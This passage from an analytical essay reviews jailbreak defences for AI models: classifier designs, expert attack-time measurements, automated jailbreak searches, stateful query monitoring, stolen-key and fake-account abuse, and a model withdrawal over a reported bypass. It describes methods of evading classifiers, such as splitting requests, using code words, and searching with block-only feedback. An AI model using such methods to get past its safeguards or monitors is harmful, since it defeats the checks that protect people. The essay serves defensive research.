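A program graded answers by awarding points for expected topics and phrases, and the most successful reports tended to exploit this. Some participants reworded the question until it no longer clearly concerned a weapon, and others got the model to write at great length, which made it more likely to mention the right terms. Sharma and colleagues examined such answers by hand and found many less useful than an unguarded model's. The pass counts therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help people got, but they may understate how much was possible, since participants had little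 reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

In the public challenge, an automated grader judged each submitted reply by comparing it with one from an unguarded model. Participants took the questions in order and could rerun the grader, so they could adapt whatever had passed one question to the next. The grader sometimes refused to grade a reply, especially on the fourth question, but Anthropic estimates that better grading would have changed only 0.26% of the verdicts.

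Anthropic points out that real attackers don't have this tool. To check an answer, they would have to follow the instructions, which is slow, difficult and dangerous. This seems right for a novice, although an expert could judge some answers by reading them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

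Quick replies also mattered. Participants in the challenge averaged about one chat per 44 seconds of estimated effort. At that pace, seven hours of work would allow about 570 tries. At one try a night, the same number would take more than a year and a half.

### The January 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the first design. One gets past the input classifier by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces within a longer text and having the model put them back together. The other gets the model to answer in code words or metaphors, which a classifier that checks only the reply can miss.

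These disguises can make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's scores less.

The new system differs from the old one in three ways. First, an "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with the request that led to it. A reply that seems to be about food flavourings looks different if the request used "flavouring" as a code word for a chemical. Reading the two together made the system harder to break but increased the computing power the classifiers need by half.

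The second change reduces compute by checking exchanges in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, since an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The third change replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced while processing the text. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which calculates

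final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the main classifier works well partly because they tend to make different mistakes. On past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the main classifier's than a second separate classifier's scores did. The probe also reads the model's internal state, which an outsider with query access can't see.

Anthropic paid people to attack each stage of the design. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows the computation each design needs relative to the first-generation system.

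| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Answered all eight | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first row shows a weaker defense than the 2025 bounty did. When the original design's thresholds were loose enough for everyday use, four attacks each got it to answer every question. The people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average, whereas the strict prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts.

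The new system clearly saves compute. Anthropic says it uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less convincing, because it compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

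The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system without the probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and there would be a 48% chance of seeing one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the first-generation system, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and Anthropic changed the guarded model, half of the questions and the rewards between tests. The direction of the results is encouraging, but one successful attack is too few to establish a rate.

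Such an attack may still exist where the fourth column shows a zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI systems, often with their developers. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Since finding a jailbreak no longer distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones, AISI also records how long its experts take to find one.

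The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, that were both tested with requests about biological misuse. Getting past the safeguards took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. On the first model, the experts found and applied an attack that was already public, but on the second they had to invent one. The longer time therefore shows that easier attacks no longer worked, not that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder.

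Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Strong protection against biological misuse, as reported in a system card, is therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles a request for malware. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, and AISI found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

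Results from 2026 show no simple upward trend. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards as the company's strongest. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven because the topic and system were different.

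*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, measured the cost in dollars of jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

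Developers are also automating the search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, to look for universal jailbreaks.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded when its only feedback was whether each attempt was blocked. The search used about 660,000 queries and $330 on accounts exempt from bans.

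### The first finder and the copiers

The time a successful attacker reports leaves out the effort of everyone who failed, just as PAIR's average of 24 queries leaves out failed attempts. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Someone deciding whether to look for such an attack should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, unless they have reason to think they are unusually good at it. The finder's 30 hours is a better guide to what a skilled attacker might need.

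Both figures describe the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, and using one that someone else has found can take much less. AISI's 10-minute result is close to a direct measurement of this, because its expert started from a public attack. Suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and 10 minutes to reuse. If the finder shares it with 100 people, the search adds about 4 minutes per person, for an average of about 14 minutes each. A novice might need longer to adapt the technique, but wouldn't have to repeat the search. A universal jailbreak is also more dangerous than a single forbidden answer because the people who copy it can ask their own questions.

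The longer a jailbreak keeps working, the more people can reuse it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Publishing a jailbreak lets more people copy it but makes the company more likely to notice it, so one that stays within a small group may last longer.

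For a small group that wants help with a weapon and keeps its methods secret, the most relevant measure is therefore how much effort it takes to find the first jailbreak. For a jailbreak that spreads on social media, the number of people who use it before the company finds and fixes it matters more. None of the human tests measured that number, and the public challenge couldn't have, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged until it ended.

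## Monitoring that links queries and accounts

Anthropic's classifiers judge each exchange on its own, so an attacker whose request is blocked can change a few words and try again without the failed attempt counting against the next one. AISI's automated search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, relied on this.

A single query from an automated jailbreak search looks like an isolated odd message, but the full series is unlike anything an honest person would send, because the search keeps whatever has worked so far and changes a little at a time. PAIR repeatedly rewords one forbidden request, and Best-of-N repeatedly misspells one. A provider can detect the pattern only if it stores earlier queries and compares new ones with them.

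### Verdicts with and without a memory

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the two kinds of monitoring formally. Suppose the queries x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on arrive in order, and a classifier returns 1 to reject a query or 0 to allow it. A stateless classifier C uses only the current query:

verdict = C(x_t)

A stateful classifier C_s also uses a stored state S, which depends on the earlier queries:

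verdict = C_s(x_t, S_(t−1))

After each query it updates the state, using a rule U that the defender chooses:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), x_t)

The state starts out empty. It can be as simple as a count of each account's blocked queries, with a rule that rejects all further queries from an account once its count reaches 50. More complex systems store a compressed version of the queries themselves.

This kind of comparison is easy in a nightly batch job, because the operator has all the day's records before releasing any result and can spend hours looking for near-copies. A chatbot provider has to decide within seconds, having seen only the earlier part of the attack. Providers that offer discounted batch services could check a whole batch for near-copies before replying to any of it.

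### Detecting near-identical images

Stateful detection began with image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph, without changing it noticeably, can alter it slightly, check the label and alter it again. This can take thousands of nearly identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this pattern. It works in three steps:

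1. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers. The detector stores these numbers separately for each account.
2. For every new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar images from the same account and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The provider closes the account, and the attacker has to open another.

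The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of images sent in random order. They then ran two standard attacks. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries. The detector can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier images to compare, and it clears the account's history after each detection, so it caught both attacks almost as early as its design allowed.

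Both attacks succeeded every time because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection, as if with a new account. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would use. They also tried disguising the queries, but their most effective disguised attack still triggered 97 detections on average. Fooling the classifier about a single image with 97 accounts costs less than $10 if a new account costs 10 cents, but nearly $1,000 if each account requires a $10 payment.

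An attacker with only one account would have to avoid detection altogether. The researchers estimate that their best attack would then take more than a year if the detector remembers each query for 100 hours.

The 0.1% false-positive rate comes from a collection of small, unrelated pictures. A real customer might upload 60 photographs of the same dog, which the detector could mistake for an attack. Loosening the threshold to spare such customers also lets more attacks through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate.

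In work on images, later attacks evade the early detectors, according to Sabolić and colleagues. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that one of those attacks still succeeds against the paper's newer detector, but only by adding so much noise to the image that the attack is no longer useful. No detector of this kind can catch a transfer attack, which needs no test queries to the target.

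### Why text is harder

An image detector can compare what pictures look like, but a monitor for text requests has to compare meanings, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two requests are alike. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with a question about killing a python, while two requests for the same weapon may have hardly a word in common. The monitor can compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

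Similarity between queries is also weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier. Few honest users send a classifier hundreds of nearly identical pictures, but thousands of people ask a chatbot to improve a cover letter in much the same words. A text monitor therefore has to find groups of similar requests and then decide whether each group is harmful.

The history of a single account may not be enough to detect an attack, because an attacker can use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests from all users. It is meant to catch hackers who divide a job into small tasks that each look like ordinary software work. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers did this with the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets.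 Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The monitor compares each new request with the average of each group of stored requests, because comparing it with every stored request would be too slow for a busy service. A language model reads the requests in a group only if the group has become suspicious. As a result, the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

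Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and tested a monitor with memory across conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, detection fell to 65.8% with memory and 55% without it, and both monitors wrongly blocked about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

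Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people kept reusing variants of the same prompt after switching accounts.

### The November 2026 experiment

Sabolić and colleagues adapted this monitor to test it against automated jailbreak searches. Their version handles each query as follows:

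1. A query classifier, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna with a written prompt, judges the query on its own.
2. An embedding model converts the query into a list of numbers.
3. The query joins the group whose average it most resembles, if the similarity is at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Otherwise it starts a new group.
4. When a group reaches five different queries, a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads them together and decides whether they amount to an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that joins the group.

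The system rejects a query if the query classifier flags it or the second model has flagged its group. If the second model clears a group, it reviews the group again each time the group roughly doubles in size, at 11 queries, then 23, then 47. A popular harmless topic with 10,000 different queries would need only 11 reviews.

The researchers tried to get 35 forbidden requests from HarmBench past the system. The requests covered violence, weapons, cybercrime, misinformation, hate speech and defamation. Five came from AISI's paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and the other 30 were among the fifth of HarmBench's standard requests that were hardest for that method's search. Hard requests favour the defender because they require a longer search, which gives the monitor more similar queries to detect.

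The attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each query. PAIR therefore ran without the target's replies, which it normally uses. The third attack in the table used PAIR's opening prompts without revising them.

| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Success against the query classifier alone | Success with group monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
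| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| PAIR's opening prompts, unrevised | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

With 35 requests, these percentages mean that group monitoring cut Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 27 successes to none and PAIR from 28 to 3.

The first two searches failed mainly because they stopped getting feedback. Their queries soon clustered into a few groups, the second model flagged those groups, and the system then blocked every new query that fell into them. In Kaneko and Baldwin's terms, the useful bits per query fall to zero, so a larger query budget no longer helps.

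The third attack's success rate also fell sharply, even though it never used feedback to choose its next prompt. Unlike delaying replies, group monitoring can therefore stop some attacks that fit into a single adaptive round.

The result held in several variations. When the researchers tested other query classifiers on 15 of the requests, PAIR succeeded on 7% to 13% of them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking had got ten easier requests past the query classifier alone within about 12,000 queries. With group monitoring, it got none of them through in 30,000, because the second model flagged each attack's group within the first five queries. A different design, which also grouped queries by a written summary of what each one asked for, again reduced the attack's success rate to 0%.

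Sabolić and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to this kind of monitoring can still succeed nearly every time, so the low figures apply only to attackers who don't adapt.

The experiment did not closely match the conditions of a commercial product. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the system let the forbidden request through, without checking whether a chatbot would then have answered it. The query classifier was a general-purpose model following a prompt, whereas Anthropic's is trained for the task. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological harm, so the results provide little evidence about the weapons requests that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop.

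### Honest users in the wrong group

The runs that produced these success rates contained no traffic from ordinary users. To measure false positives, the researchers collected 803,108 opening messages from public collections of chatbot conversations and removed everything that might be harmful, including mild profanity and role-play, which left 560,144. They first sent the system 20,000 of these messages so that it had some groups to start with, and then mixed the attack into further harmless traffic.

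The system with group monitoring blocked 3.5% of the harmless queries, ten times the 0.35% that the query classifier blocked alone. The system's rate stayed at about 4% when the researchers varied the mixture from 5 to 50 harmless queries per attack query.

A 3.5% false positive rate is high for a large provider. Out of a million queries, 100 of them from an attacker, the system would block about 35,000 honest ones. Even if it caught all 100 of the attacker's queries, only about one in 350 blocked queries would be part of the attack. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, though they cover far fewer subjects.

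The researchers expect the rate to be higher in real use because real traffic contains the borderline messages they removed. They think a better prompt for the second model could lower it, but they left that for later work. The similarity threshold involves the same tradeoff as it does for images. A lower threshold puts more legitimate queries into large groups that the second model then flags, while a higher one scatters the attack's queries so that fewer groups are caught.

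A mistake by a stateless filter denies one person one answer, but if the second model wrongly flags a group, everyone who later asks something similar is denied an answer too. A provider could avoid some of this harm by using the flag to alert its staff, or to apply a stricter check, instead of blocking at once. But a search that takes only a few minutes could then finish before anyone acted.

The monitor can compare a query only with traffic that the provider has kept, so with 30 days of stored traffic it couldn't recognise a pattern that began six weeks earlier. Storing traffic for longer means keeping more of what honest people have typed. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by storing the 256 numbers for each image instead of the image, but the second model in the text monitor has to read some of the actual queries.

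### What limits, bans and identity checks assume

Sabolić's monitor works without knowing which account sent a query. Providers do know, and most of their older controls depend on it.

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It slows an attacker only if the cap is low and the attacker has few accounts. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition API allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the attack that needed 14,720 queries would take about eight minutes. To stretch it to a month, Google would have had to cap each user at about 490 queries a day, which would have made the service useless to many businesses. Even with that cap, an attacker who divided the work among 100 accounts would finish in about seven hours.

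Banning an account works only if the user can't cheaply get another. AISI's search made about 660,000 queries for $330, using accounts that were exempt from bans. If the provider had banned an account after every 1,000 queries, the search would have needed about 660 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost twice as much as the queries.

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The total does not show how many different people held those accounts or how many of them came back.

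Identity checks make new accounts more expensive because a phone number or credit card costs money, and passports are harder to obtain in bulk. But strict checks also exclude honest people who have no suitable document or don't want to hand one over to use a chatbot. The checks work only if the person who passed is the one sending the queries.

All three controls treat the account as a stand-in for a person. In two well-documented episodes, it wasn't.

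### Storm-2139 and its borrowed customers

Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service can build OpenAI's models into their own software. The software sends an API key, a secret string of characters, with every request. The service treats anyone who has the key as the customer.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to get into their AI service accounts. TechTarget reports that, according to Microsoft, the group used stolen Azure OpenAI keys. The group then altered what the services could do and resold access, with detailed instructions for making forbidden material. Much of that material was sexual imagery of celebrities who had not consented.

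Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. Some providers offered several levels of service at different prices. Someone who was apparently trying to blame others emailed Microsoft's lawyers and claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but if it is roughly right, thousands of people were sending requests under the names of customers who knew nothing about it.

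None of the usual controls fits this case. Identity checks would not have helped, because the real customers could have passed them. Many of those customers were presumably businesses, whose rate limits have to be high enough for their own software. Banning the account would have cut off the victim, while the group moved on to another stolen key. Replacing the key locks out the intruders without cutting off the customer, but someone has to notice the theft first.

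A monitor that compares requests could have had more evidence. If an account had been used to summarise invoices, a sudden request for images of celebrities would stand out. Requests sent with different stolen keys may also have resembled one another, since the buyers were following the same instructions. Microsoft does not say whether it found the group by either method.

In December 2024 Microsoft took legal action against people rather than accounts, suing ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the group relied on. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* announced the case in January 2025, after the court unsealed the complaint. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States.

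According to Microsoft, the seizure disrupted the group's business, and members began to blame one another in online chats and in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. This is good evidence that the lawsuit alarmed them. It is harder to tell how much misuse fell as a result, because Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after.

### Networks of false accounts

The second episode involved fake accounts and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do it with Claude. Distillation depends on sending a very large number of queries without being stopped. Most of the requests are harmless, and they are neither jailbreaks nor attempts to extract training data.

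Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

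The average comes to about 670 exchanges per account. A heavy user could easily reach that in a few weeks, so a per-account limit strict enough to slow the campaigns much would also have inconvenienced many honest users. Bans were only slightly more effective, because the network replaced the accounts that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

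The content of the requests alone did little to reveal the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A model that checked a group of such prompts for harmful intent, as in Sabolić's experiment, might well find none. The campaigns were recognizable because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

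Anthropic therefore looked for links between the accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This description leaves out the accused companies' side, but a provider can check signals of this kind in its own records.

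The company also tightened its identity checks, but only for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Starting there seems sensible because it doesn't affect most customers, but a network blocked from one route can try others.

The campaigns continued after February. CyberScoop reports that by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company was now accusing seven Chinese labs. The largest campaign, by operators linked to Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 850 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate that rules out a person typing but is common for legitimate software.

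In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the amount of Claude's written-out reasoning that the distillers could obtain by around 90% to 99%, according to early evidence. Anthropic achieved this largely by making the reasoning harder to extract from the model, which works regardless of who holds the account. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and said its false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

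## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required business customers to let it store all their traffic with the model for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. On 12 June, Anthropic took the model offline worldwide after the US government learned of a jailbreak and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

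### Answers from a weaker model

Fable 5 belongs to a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic released the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had roughly 200 partners by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

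The safeguards on Fable 5 include classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, and the system tells the user. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus.

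An honest user is usually better off with an answer from Opus 4.8 than with a refusal. The fallback also makes a jailbreak less valuable to an attacker, who gains only the difference between what Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would have told them. But the notice of the switch lets the attacker know that the classifier caught the request, which is the only feedback AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs. Anthropic could hide the switch, but honest users would then get weaker answers without knowing why.

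### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin can stop some jailbreaks as well as some ordinary classifier errors. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1. A request for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) scores 0.9, and a request to look for common flaws in a program scores 0.6. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 0.25. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.7, the disguised exploit request scores 0.65 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 0.4, it stops the disguised exploit request, and only the disguised request to look for common flaws gets through, with a score of 0.35.

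The stricter classifier also blocks undisguised requests to find common flaws, which programmers have good reason to make. A block is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent, so Anthropic can't treat everyone who triggers a fallback as an attacker.

### Tests before the release

An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a short hacking task, restarting or rewinding the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier models did, but Anthropic reports that the attacker had some successes on these mostly simple tasks.

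AISI did better than the bounty hunters. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a launch-day post by AISI's Xander Davies. Within a few hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task using software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

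Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress when it released the model. It said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that they could be detected before anyone used them at scale. The system card, as quoted by SC Media, described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult" but not impossible.

The bounty hunters' result after a thousand hours and AISI's after a few days are compatible, partly because AISI's testers are specialists with their own automated tools, and partly because neither group had a complete universal jailbreak. AISI's result is more worrying for a public model, because the best attackers matter more than the average ones.

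### The Amazon report and the export controls

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the launch one hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

A report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had more serious consequences. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE.

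On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A company whose software sent requests to Fable 5 could also have broken the rules by letting a foreign employee use that software.

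Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A ban based on nationality is a strange response to a jailbreak, because the same prompt works for an American. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have left Fable 5 open to every attacker in the United States with US citizenship. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone only because it couldn't separate users by nationality.

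The withdrawal also cut off defenders. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Before the ban, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks had welcomed the public release, telling Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", whereas wide access would let defenders work as fast as attackers.

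### How dangerous the bypass was

The government based its case on who had reported the problem and how Anthropic had reacted. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. If officials believed that anyone might soon use the model for serious cyberattacks, waiting for a complete analysis would have looked risky.

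Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to other companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Every model has some narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing every model that has one would leave none on the market.

After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published its findings in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work.

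These tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the method itself, which might also have worked on harder flaws. Checking this would require trying the method on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, states that the method exposed no such abilities but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

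Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's view of the safeguards in general, but it doesn't show that the government accepted Anthropic's account of the Amazon report.

Some outsiders thought the lack of a procedure for handling jailbreaks was the bigger problem. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, describes the severity of the flaw as contested and mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. It argues that jailbreaks are fundamental to machine learning, so the government needs a standing process to reproduce each one, test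 it on other companies' models, judge how severe it is and choose a proportionate response. The options range from a patch, through identity checks, to cutting off public access, and the government had gone almost straight to the last of these with Fable 5.

Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI, noted that Anthropic sent senior safety staff, including Nicholas Carlini, to meet the Commerce Department. Carlini co-authored several of the attacks and tests described in earlier sections. Willison also quoted an Axios report that one possible resolution was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, though this might not be achievable.

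### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, which the government approved on 26 June.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Repeated tries might still get past it, but Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques.

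The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers lost some use of Fable 5 so that the classifier could block a technique that, by Anthropic's account, only gave access to routine defensive work. This tradeoff makes more sense as a condition of the model's return.

The company also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks.

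### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, neither side had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's draft covers cyber jailbreaks only and scores each one on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they could already use, including other AI models.
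2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
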